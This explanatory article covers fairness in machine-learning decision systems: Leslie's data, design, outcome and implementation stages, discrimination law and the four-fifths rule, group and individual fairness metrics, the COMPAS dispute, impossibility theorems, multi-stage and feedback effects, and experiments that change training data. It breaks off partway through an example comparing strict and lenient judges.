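# Fairness in AI systems across four stages: data, design, outcome and implementation

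## The four stages and the terms needed to discuss them

Fairness in artificial intelligence concerns whether AI systems, and the people who build and use them, treat individuals and groups justly. Researchers and regulators took up the subject because organisations use these systems to help decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or medical treatment. Most rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and applies them to new people. A system can treat a group badly for several different reasons, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

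A tool that shortlists job applicants can go wrong at any of the four stages. A software company (the vendor) builds the tool from records of past applicants and managers' ratings of the people they hired, and an employer (the deployer) uses it. The data is unfair if the records include few women or if managers habitually marked women down. The design is at fault if the vendor defines a good employee as one who stays for five years, which counts against people who left to care for a child. The outcome is unfair if the tool shortlists men at a much higher rate than equally capable women. Even with better data, the implementation would be at fault if recruiters short of time rejected everyone below a certain score without reading their applications, when the vendor meant the score to be one piece of information among several.

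### What a model learns from

A model learns from past cases, called its training data. Developers normally hold some cases back to test the model. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe an imaginary loan-approval system with 1,000 past cases: 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300, unused until then, for a final test.

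The target variable is the measurable quantity that a team builds its model to predict, and the label is the recorded value of that quantity for each past case. The target is rarely the thing the organisation wants to know. For example, an employer wants to know who will be a good employee, but no database records this. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office or ICO (2023), uses this example in its fairness guidance and notes that performance reviews and sales figures are only indirect indicators of a good employee. A measurable quantity that stands in for another is called a proxy.

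Suresh and Guttag describe several ways proxies can go wrong. Some are too simple, as when a college measures a student's success only by grade average. Others are distorted by differences in how closely groups are monitored. If a company monitors one factory more closely than the rest, it will record more errors there, and may respond by monitoring that factory even more closely. Accuracy can also differ between groups. For example, a medical dataset may record who received a diagnosis, but doctors miss some conditions more often in some patients than in others.

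"Proxy" can also mean an input that reveals a trait the developers left out. For example, a lender's model might find a link between creditworthiness and the correct use of capital letters in loan applications. The ICO points out that such a model might penalise people with dyslexia, even without any record of who has it.

Collecting more data can fix a shortage of data, but it doesn't fix a bad label if the new records are labelled the same way. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two invented colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. The other builds a model to rate job candidates from their résumés, using scores people had given earlier candidates as the label. He too finds that women do badly and collects more records of women,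 but nothing changes because the human scores were biased and the new records have the same bias.

### Leslie's four-part principle

The division into data, design, outcome and implementation comes from *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for British civil servants. Leslie wrote it for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and the government adopted it as official guidance for the public sector. Leslie sets a "minimum required threshold of fairness" without trying to settle what fairness is. This threshold is the principle of "discriminatory non-harm", which requires the designers and users of AI to do no harm to others through biased or discriminatory outcomes. A system has to meet it at all four stages.

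Data fairness requires datasets that are representative, relevant, accurate and generalisable. A sample with too many members of a disadvantaged group can do harm, as can one with too few. There must also be enough data for the purpose, and it must be recent enough to describe the current population. For the shortlisting tool, the hardest requirement to meet is that the data come from unprejudiced sources, because any prejudiced ratings in the training data become the "ground truth" that the model reproduces. Leslie asks teams to keep a Dataset Factsheet, a running record of where the data came from and how the team judged its quality.

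Design fairness requires that a model's target variable, its inputs and the correlations it relies on are not unreasonable, morally objectionable or unjustifiable. The team should ask at the outset who might lose from its choice of target. Later it should search the trained model for hidden proxies and confirm that the same procedure applies to everyone. If a model that processes social data is too complex for anyone to confirm that its inferences are free of discrimination, Leslie advises the team to choose a more transparent one. A shortlisting tool that runs on a large language model would have trouble meeting this requirement.

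Outcome fairness means that the system does not have discriminatory or inequitable effects on people's lives. The team must decide what would count as a fair result and how to measure it. Leslie lists six formal definitions of fairness and warns that they conflict, so a team cannot adopt them all. The team should choose criteria that suit the particular use, then publish a Fairness Position Statement explaining them in plain language to the people the system affects.

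Implementation fairness requires users with enough training to apply the system responsibly and without bias. The best-known danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's advice even when other information gives reason to doubt it. A recruiter may stop looking for the tool's mistakes, or may follow a low score even when the application in front of them is excellent. Leslie also describes the opposite error, in which some users distrust automated advice so much that they ignore it when it is sound. The suggested precautions include teaching users some statistics, avoiding human-like descriptions of the system, and designing the screen to show the system's reasons and level of confidence.

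To put the principle to work, the team carries out a self-assessment at every stage of the project, in three steps:

1. Identify which parts of fairness are at issue at this stage.
2. Examine how this particular project might create risks under each of them.
3. Correct the problems found, strengthen weak points, and take precautions against likely future ones.

One stage of the work can involve several parts of fairness. Leslie notes that data, design and outcome fairness may all matter when a team is preparing its data. The vendor of the shortlisting tool would then have to ask whether the managers' ratings are impartial, whether a rating is a sensible stand-in for ability, and how a biased rating would affect the shortlist. If the answers reveal a problem, the third step might mean replacing the ratings with work test results.

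### Discrimination and the four-fifths rule

"Discriminatory" also has a legal meaning. The law forbids discrimination based on certain traits, called protected characteristics. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook that updates the 2019 guide, lists those in Britain's Equality Act 2010: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, pregnancy or maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation.

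Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as when an employer rejects a well-qualified applicant over their age. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a group without adequate justification. For example, a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers excludes many foreign nationals, however fluent they are. American lawyers call the two kinds of discrimination disparate treatment and disparate impact.

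Machine learning blurs the line between direct and indirect discrimination. Leslie and colleagues describe a job application filter that learns from years in which an employer hired mostly white men. It picks up features connected with race and sex and screens out women and ethnic minority candidates. They give this as an example of adverse treatment based on protected characteristics, which is how they define direct discrimination. But if the filter never receives anyone's race or sex, it also looks like indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule has unequal effects. What a claimant has to prove can depend on which description fits.

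The usual first measure of indirect discrimination is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose the shortlisting tool considers 200 men and 100 women.

Selection rates: men 60 ÷ 200 = 30%; women 21 ÷ 100 = 21%.

Impact ratio for women: 21% ÷ 30% = 0.70.

Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) covers race, sex and ethnic groups, and goes back to guidelines that federal agencies adopted on 25 August 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, gives that date in its official questions and answers, *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how the existing requirements on adverse impact may apply to selection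 tools that use AI.

The rule is crude. If the tool had shortlisted three more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the tool would have passed, even though a woman's chance of selection would still have been 24%, compared with 30% for a man. A low ratio also doesn't identify the cause, which could be the ratings, the choice of target, or an applicant pool that differed from the start.

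Its official standing is also in doubt. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, Courthouse News, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the EEOC's guidelines in June, objecting that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the commission's decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring has also gone to the White House for review. Employers and auditors can still calculate impact ratios whatever happens to the guidelines.

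### Output, outcome and the move to six parts

An impact ratio for the shortlisting tool could be calculated from the tool's scores or from the interviews that followed, and the two results may differ. Leslie and colleagues define the output as what the system produces from its input data, such as a prediction or a score, and the outcome as the overall effect. In a hospital, the output might be a suggested diagnosis. The outcome is the treatment the patient gets after a clinician accepts or overrules the suggestion, and its effect on the patient's health. In recruitment, a score of 62 is an output, and whether the applicant gets an interview is part of the outcome. That depends on where the employer sets the pass mark, how many posts are open and whether a recruiter reads the application anyway, so two employers using the same tool could see the same score for the same woman and treat her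 differently.

The workbook also replaces the four parts from 2019 with six. It keeps data fairness almost unchanged and gives design and implementation fairness longer names. It adds "application fairness" and "ecosystem fairness" and replaces outcome fairness with "metric-based fairness".

Application fairness concerns the purpose of a system and the decisions about where, when and how to use it. Leslie and colleagues give the example of live facial recognition that searches for suspects at public events. Even if the system is accurate and meant to protect the public, communities with a history of heavy surveillance may find its use disproportionate. Similarly, the ICO says that equal accuracy across groups would not make it lawful or fair for a private company to scan thousands of faces a day in a public place without safeguards. The purpose of a system can also narrow the options its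 users consider. A model that identifies children at risk may lead social workers to focus on whether to take a child into care, when supporting the family might have been better.

The four-stage scheme has no separate stage for deciding whether to deploy a system. This decision fits best under implementation, because the organisation that makes it usually also decides who will use the system and what training they will receive.

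Ecosystem fairness covers the economic, legal, cultural and political institutions around a project. If firms that seek only commercial gain control the funding for AI, or if development teams all come from similar backgrounds, that will influence which systems get built and whom they serve. The idea is sound enough as social analysis, but a project team can do little about it. A vendor of a shortlisting tool, for example, cannot reform the market for research funding. The workbook is also vaguer here than anywhere else about what a team should do.

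The change from outcome to metric-based fairness narrows what this stage covers. In 2019 the test was whether a system had inequitable effects on people's lives. Metric-based fairness deals with how the system's predictions and errors fall on different groups. A team could satisfy its chosen metric and publish its reasons while recruiters used the scores in a way that shut women out. Leslie and colleagues do cover real effects elsewhere, in the general principle and in the duty of public bodies to monitor a system after launch. But they blur their own distinction by beginning several definitions of formal metrics with "An outcome is fair if". Keeping outcome fairness as a separate heading avoids this confusion.

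### Sources of harm across the life cycle

Where Leslie sets out what a team owes to the people affected, Suresh and Guttag, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, trace how harm gets in. They were reacting to the habit of blaming everything on "biased data". In their first version of the framework, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), they counted six sources. The revision of 2021 has seven:

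- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, and the world is unjust.
- Representation bias: the sample has too few cases of some group. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset on which researchers trained many image classifiers in the 2010s, came from the United States and about 2% from India.
- Measurement bias: the inputs or labels are poor proxies, or poorer for some groups than for others.
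- Aggregation bias: one model serves groups for whom the same input means different things.
- Learning bias: the developers' choice of what to optimise widens gaps in performance. This is the later addition.
- Evaluation bias: the test data or the measures of success do not fit the people on whom the system will be used.
- Deployment bias: people use the system for something other than its intended purpose, as when courts used scores that predicted reoffending to help set the length of sentences.

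The first three belong mainly under data fairness, though choosing a label is also a design decision. Aggregation and learning bias belong under design, and deployment bias under implementation. Evaluation bias belongs to both data and outcome, since a team with poor test data will misjudge its results. Nothing in the list corresponds to outcome fairness itself, because Suresh and Guttag treat the outcome as the harm whose sources they are trying to find.

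They also write the process as a chain of functions, which is useful for seeing why some remedies fail. Let X be what one would ideally know about people and Y what one would ideally predict. A sampling function *s* selects some people from the population. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn X and Y into the recorded inputs X′ and labels Y′. Training then produces a model *f* that predicts Y′ from X′. Finally, a function *h* combines the model with a new person's details *x* and the surrounding circumstances *z* to give a real decision:

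d = h(f, x, z)

The colleague with the résumé model collected data on more women, which changed *s*. But his problem was in *t*, the step from true ability to a human score, which more sampling could not fix. The function *h* represents the recruiters, including their pass marks and habits. Developers seldom control or model *h*, so a tool that does well in tests can still do harm in use.

### Who weighs the stages

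Listing the four stages leaves open how to weigh them and who should do so. Leslie's threshold partly resolves this by requiring a system to pass at all four stages, so good data cannot make up for a bad target. But the tests depend on words such as "reasonable" and "justifiable", which a vendor and a rejected applicant are likely to interpret differently. The threshold also doesn't set priorities, such as whether an employer with a fixed budget should pay for better labels or for training its recruiters.

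The guides respond mostly by recommending procedures. When the most accurate model overall is worse for a marginalised group, Leslie and colleagues tell the technical staff to consult the wider team and, where possible, the people affected about whether the trade-off is acceptable. The team should then give its reasons for choosing a fairness metric in the published position statement. The ICO wants organisations to document and justify their trade-offs, and notes that UK data protection law requires them, depending on the context, to seek the views of affected people or of representatives such as trade unions. It adds that teams should expect to go back and forth between the stages, and reminds organisations to consider whether they should be processing the data at all.

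Suresh and Guttag decline to give a checklist of remedies because it would imply that a complete and general set of solutions exists. They acknowledge that people's priorities can conflict. In predictive policing, the police may care most about not missing dangerous people, while the communities they police may care most about innocent people being marked as dangerous. Better engineering may reduce both kinds of error, but it cannot determine which matters more.

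These replies cover whom an organisation should consult and what it should record, but not whose view prevails when the people consulted disagree, so in practice the organisation that wants the system decides. The firmest exception is in a passage that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, contributed to the 2023 workbook. The Commission says that a public body should not use a system it expects to lead to unlawful discrimination. In other cases, much depends on what the organisation can find out about its own system, and different methods give information about different stages. A researcher who sends a tool two applications that differ only in the applicant's name can detect that the name changes the score, but not whether the training data or the choice of target caused the change. Interviews with the developers might reveal the cause, but would reveal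 little about how recruiters treat the scores.

| Stage | Kinds of evidence that bear on it |
|---|---|
| Data fairness | Experiments that change the training data; fieldwork with developers; case histories |
| Design fairness | Experiments that change the target, inputs or model; fieldwork with developers; case histories |
| Outcome fairness | Theorems about fairness measures; paired tests; records of systems in use; audits required by law |
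| Implementation fairness | Trials with decision-makers; records of systems in use; case histories and inquiries into decisions to deploy |

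## What mathematics proves about fair outcomes

There is more mathematical work on outcome fairness than on the other three stages, because much of outcome fairness can be expressed as a comparison of rates between groups. Theorems about those rates hold for any method of sorting people, whether a neural network, a questionnaire or a judge. The theorems are also narrow, because they use only a table of predictions and recorded results and assume the records are correct.

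### Measures that compare groups

Suppose a lender tests a model on 2,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of two groups. The model flags those it predicts will default, and the lender already knows who did.

| | Group A, flagged | Group A, not flagged | Group B, flagged | Group B, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 350 | 150 | 140 | 60 |
| Repaid | 150 | 350 | 60 | 740 |

A "positive" is a borrower the model flags, which is bad for the borrower. Flagged borrowers who defaulted are true positives, and flagged borrowers who repaid are false positives. Unflagged borrowers who repaid are true negatives, and unflagged borrowers who defaulted are false negatives. The base rate of default is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

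Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. This model flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it doesn't meet that requirement. The impact ratio makes the same comparison by dividing group A's approval rate by group B's. If the lender approves everyone the model doesn't flag, the approval rates are 50% for group A and 80% for group B, a ratio of 0.63.

Equal true positive rates mean that the model catches the same share of actual defaulters in each group. Here it catches 350 of 500 in group A and 140 of 200 in group B, or 70% in both. The false negative rate (FNR), the share of defaulters it misses, is therefore 30% in both. But the false positive rate (FPR), the share of reliable borrowers it flags, is 150 out of 500 in group A and 60 out of 800 in group B, or 30% against 7.5%. A reliable borrower in group A is thus four times as likely to be flagged.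 Equalised odds, also called error rate balance, requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who defaulted. It is 70% in both groups, so a loan officer can draw the same conclusion from a flag whichever group the borrower belongs to.

Calibration applies this idea to scores instead of flags. Among people with a score of 0.3, the same share should turn out to have the trait in each group, and in the stricter version that share should be 30%. Equal predictive value does not guarantee calibration. In the lender's table, a flag means a 70% risk in both groups, but no flag means a 30% risk in group A and 7.5% in group B. Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive value either. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that scores can be distributed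 differently across groups, so one group's flagged members might score just above the cut-off and the other's far above it.

The lender's model is equally good at catching defaulters in both groups, but it treats reliable borrowers from group A much worse than reliable borrowers from group B.

### Measures that compare individuals

Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, give the formal version. Let D(u, v) be the distance between two people for the task in hand, from 0 to 1, let C(u) be the chances of each result for person u, and let d measure how far apart two sets of chances are:

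d(C(u), C(v)) ≤ α × D(u, v)

With α set to 1, two applicants who are 0.05 apart in ability can differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of an interview. D is difficult to set because someone has to decide how far apart two people are, and the parties to a discrimination claim often disagree about this.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed a causal alternative in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). They define a prediction as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, after accounting for everything else that would have changed as a result. Changing only the name on a job application does not test this, because the same person born into another group might have gone to a different school. In their example, an insurer charges more for red cars. Aggressive drivers like red cars, but so do members of one ethnic group, who drive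 no worse than anyone else. A careful driver from that group therefore pays extra, but probably would not have as a member of another group. Applying the definition requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else, and analysts with different models can reach opposite verdicts on the same data.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The conflict between these measures became a public argument in 2016, over a tool called COMPAS. US courts use it to score defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The company Northpointe developed it, and race is not among its inputs. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and gives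 these results over two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe defended the scores by saying that their predictive values were about equal, so a higher-risk score meant much the same for either group. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race.

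Critics objected that ProPublica had set its cut-off too low, but Chouldechova found large gaps in error rates at the higher cut-off they preferred, and among defendants with few earlier offences. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After adjustment for age, sex, criminal record and type of charge, they were still 1.72 times as high. A reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affects the predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

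Chouldechova also calculated how the gap in false positive rates could affect sentences. If a court gives every defendant above the cut-off the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum, the average difference in penalty between Black and white defendants who do not reoffend is the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and penalties a year apart, that is about two and a half months. Courts do not sentence so mechanically, and a score might instead be used to offer extra support, in which case a false positive would benefit the defendant.

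### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' figures were connected by simple arithmetic. Take N people with base rate p. The number with the trait is pN, and the tool catches all but a share FNR of them:

TP = (1 − FNR) × p × N

Since PPV is the share of flagged people who have the trait, the number of false positives follows:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by the number of people without the trait, (1 − p)N, gives the identity:

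FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the lender's table, PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 for both groups, and only p differs.

Group A, p = 50%: 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 30%

Group B, p = 20%: 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 7.5%

The fourfold gap between reliable borrowers comes entirely from the base rates. The lender can close it only by letting the predictive values or the false negative rates differ. The same tradeoff applied in Broward County. Chouldechova calculated that the tool would have had to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% in ProPublica's figures, to give Black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants while keeping the predictive values equal.

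In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem about scores. They set three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the trait being predicted, and the same average score in both groups for people who lack it. No scoring method can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

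The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of people with the trait and x the average score of people without it, each the same in both groups. Then in each group

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p

and therefore

x = p × (1 − y + x)

Neither x nor the bracket depends on the group, so if p differs between the groups, the bracket must be zero. Then x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score is always a solution, though a court would learn nothing from it.

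The conflict extends to demographic parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score cannot satisfy even two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration, if each is applied to the whole range of scores. Demographic parity and calibration conflict directly, because calibrated scores average to each group's base rate. Smola and Smola also note that researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s.

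### Whether fairness requires these measures

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Hedden argued that most of the measures in the theorems are not requirements of fairness, so their conflict matters little. The argument uses an imaginary case in which each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do better.

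In room A, 12 people have coins labelled with a 0.75 chance of heads and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, so the base rates are equal. But if we predict heads for every coin labelled above 0.5, the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Errors are more common in room B because its coins are harder to predict. Hedden considers eleven proposed fairness measures, and this example violates all of them except calibration within groups, though nobody has treated either room unfairly.

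The argument establishes that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it doesn't clear COMPAS of unfairness, and Hedden doesn't claim that it does. A coin's label is its true chance, while a risk score is an estimate from questionnaires and police records that may describe one group less accurately than another. Race also affects people's lives in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness somewhere, and suggests that the best remedy may be to change something outside the algorithm, such as how courts act on the scores. According to a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published in summary, Hedden is right that the measures are not necessary for every system, but some may be necessary for widely used ones.

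Philosophers have since challenged calibration, the one measure Hedden did not reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an objection by Hu (2025) that a score calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will be miscalibrated for some other grouping of the same people unless it is perfectly accurate. An imperfect score therefore cannot mean the same thing for every group. Others defend measures based on errors. Babic and Johnson King (2025) treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence that a decision-maker does not care equally about both groups. Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its owners could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Error rates alone cannot establish this kind of unfairness, because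 it also depends on what the owners could have done.

### How close a real system can come

The other main reply is to keep the measures but not require groups to be exactly equal on them. In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues calculated which combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and predictive value are possible if groups may differ slightly on each. When they allowed differences of up to five percentage points, they found many workable combinations as long as the groups' base rates were less than 20 points apart.

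ProPublica's figures can be used to check whether COMPAS could have been approximately fair. Suppose the results for white defendants stayed the same, but the tool caught only 47.5% of Black reoffenders, and 64% of the Black defendants it flagged reoffended. By Chouldechova's identity, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 28%, and the gaps between the groups would be under five points on all three measures. Approximate fairness was therefore arithmetically possible, but it would have meant missing more than half of the Black defendants who reoffended.

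Bell and colleagues also looked at 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, on subjects including school exams, loans and diabetes. In most tasks, they found a set of people whom a system could select while keeping all three measures approximately equal. For example, when they predicted travel time in a US survey, they could do this across racial groups whose base rates differed by up to 20.6 points, as long as the system selected no more than 55% of people. But they found no such set for boys and girls in a Ukrainian language exam, where the base rates differed by only 6.4 points, apparently because the predicted result was rare.

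The program that searched for these sets was given everyone's true result, so the experiment showed only that a fair selection existed, not that a model could find it from the information available beforehand. This also helps to reconcile the findings with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that even approximate versions of their three conditions require nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem's requirements tighten as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a tolerance of five points is still fairly loose.

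Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why better predictions help. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they define a total unfairness budget:

budget = mean squared error × (the group's share of people with the trait − its share of people without it)

The budget is the sum of two weighted gaps, one in calibration and one in the average scores of people with the same true result. Halving the squared error halves the budget. A fairness adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to the other, and one that lowers accuracy increases the budget. But a gap against a group can cancel a gap in its favour, so the gaps can be large even when the budget is small.

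Passing a long list of tests does not prove that a system is fair either. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. For example, a lender that equalises average scores may leave one group's scores more spread out, and there can be large gaps in particular jobs or branches even when the totals are equal. Under their theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, which is broader than most people's idea of injustice, but the result is still a good reason to distrust a certificate based on three or four metrics.

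### Why fair stages can add up to an unfair process

All these results concern a single prediction, but most decisions about people have several stages. Suppose an employer screens applications, then sets a test, then holds interviews, and at each stage women pass at 0.9 times the rate of men. Every stage passes the four-fifths rule comfortably. The whole process does not:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

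If 50% of men and 45% of women pass each of three hiring stages, 125 out of 1,000 male applicants get a job, compared with 91 out of 1,000 female applicants. If a different vendor supplies each stage, all three vendors can report acceptable figures, and only the employer can see the combined gap.

Stages can interact in ways that are harder to spot. Dwork and colleagues consider a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally able and have the same chance of being hired, but the company places Alice with a stronger colleague and Bob with weaker ones. Each manager applies the promotion rule fairly, and Bob is promoted while Alice is not. If the company regularly places members of a minority with stronger colleagues, they will rarely be promoted, although an auditor who checked hiring and promotion separately would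 find nothing wrong. The same result can occur without malice, for example if a company tries to help minority recruits by putting each of them on a team with an experienced mentor.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large even with only two stages. They propose designing the first stage with the second in mind, so that similar people have similar chances of being hired and of being placed among any given set of rivals. The people running the first stage need to know roughly how later managers will compare people, but the company doesn't have to fix its promotion policy permanently.

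### Delayed effects and feedback loops

A decision can also change the people it concerns. Liu, Dean and colleagues studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), with lending as their main example. A borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default. Approving more applicants from a disadvantaged group can therefore lower the group's average score if the extra loans go to people who are likely to default.

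Suppose repayment adds 75 points to a person's score and default takes away 150. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Among 100 applicants from one group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 10 have a 70% chance, 40 have a 50% chance, and the rest are less likely to repay.

| Loans approved | Average change in score across the 100 applicants |
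|---|---|
| 20 (the lender's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 30 | +11.3 |
| 70 (the same share as in the other group) | −3.8 |

A modest increase in lending helps the group, but full demographic parity leaves it worse off than if the lender had approved nobody. Liu and colleagues found that requiring equal true positive rates could cause similar harm, but that either rule could also help. The result depends on how creditworthiness is distributed within the group and how much a default harms the borrower, neither of which appears in a table of errors. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

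When the organisation retrains its model on the results of its own decisions, the effect becomes a feedback loop. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If its first model underrates a group, the next one will have few records that could correct the mistake. Defaults among people the lender should not have approved will also seem to confirm the mistake.

People may also change their behaviour in response to a system, so base rates are not fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, use this to get around the impossibility theorem. In their model, an institution first adds some randomness to its classifications so that error rates are equal across groups. It then adjusts the rewards or penalties for each group until both comply at the same rate. With base rates now equal, the predictive values are equal too.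 However, two people with the same classification may get different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this to fines that rise with income. Many people accept such fines, but basing fines on race would be direct discrimination.

### What the theorems leave open

This mathematics doesn't determine which measure to use. Leslie's advice to choose a measure that suits the tool's use, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats, rules some out. For example, requiring equal false positive rates would make little sense for a tool that offers children free tutoring, because the children who miss out are the ones it fails to flag. But when both kinds of error do serious harm, somebody has to decide whose errors matter more, as Amsterdam's officials did when they built a model to detect welfare fraud. The principle of treating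 like cases alike doesn't settle this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, like cases could be people who go on to behave in the same way, which favours equal error rates, or people with the same score, which favours equal predictive value.

The theorems also assume that the labels are correct. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but the records show only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people with no recorded reoffence may have reoffended. Suppose that half the members of two groups reoffend, and that the police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40% and 25%. A score that passes the calibration test on those records would rate the more heavily policed group as more dangerous, even though both groups reoffend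 at the same rate.

Demographic parity is the only group measure that needs no label, which is an advantage when the records are suspect. But even a perfect predictor fails it when the groups' true base rates differ. Altering the data until the recorded base rates match doesn't solve the problem either. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports that Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The traditional measures then appeared to show parity, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when they measured the result against data from audit studies.

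## Experiments that change the training data

A table of error rates shows which group a model serves worse, but not where the errors came from. To find out, researchers can train the same kind of model several times on different data and keep everything else fixed. If a diagnostic model gets worse for women when researchers remove women's scans from the training data, and recovers when they put the scans back, the mix of scans was a cause of the errors.

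### Four faults and their repairs

| Fault in the data | Example | Effect of more records of the same kind | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from a group | Few women among heart attack records | Helps, if they include that group | Collect more cases from the group |
| Poorly measured inputs | Photographs too dark to show a face clearly | Helps little | Measure better, or add new inputs |
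| Labels that record biased decisions | Managers' ratings that mark women down | Reproduces the bias more precisely | Get labels from another source, such as a work test |
| Selective labels | Repayment records for approved borrowers only | Leaves out the same people | Learn what happens to some of those refused |

A representative dataset can still have too few cases from a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a sample of 10,000 people that mirrors the population will contain only 100 of its members. Developers can collect more records from a small group, or give its records extra weight in training, as Amsterdam did with its welfare-fraud model.

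Errors that seem to come from a shortage of cases can come from poor measurement. Microsoft's 2022 statement *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* describes errors in the company's face-matching service that people first attributed to unfairness, but that came from dark or blurry pictures. Adding more dark photographs to the training data would not have solved the problem. Microsoft acknowledged that poor pictures can be more common in some demographic groups, and released a tool that warns customers about poor lighting, blur or an awkward head angle.

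Selective labels occur when an organisation only learns the results for people it selected. They can bias a model's predictions in either direction. Suppose loan officers approved members of one group only if they made an excellent impression at interview, and nobody recorded the impression. The approved borrowers would repay unusually often, so a model trained on their records would overestimate how likely the rest of the group was to repay. If the officers had been unusually lenient towards the group, the model would underestimate it.

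A lender can learn more by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them will default and be worse off. Courts can't release defendants at random, but researchers can compare strict and lenient judges. Suppose each judge hears 100 similar cases:

- The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 reoffend.
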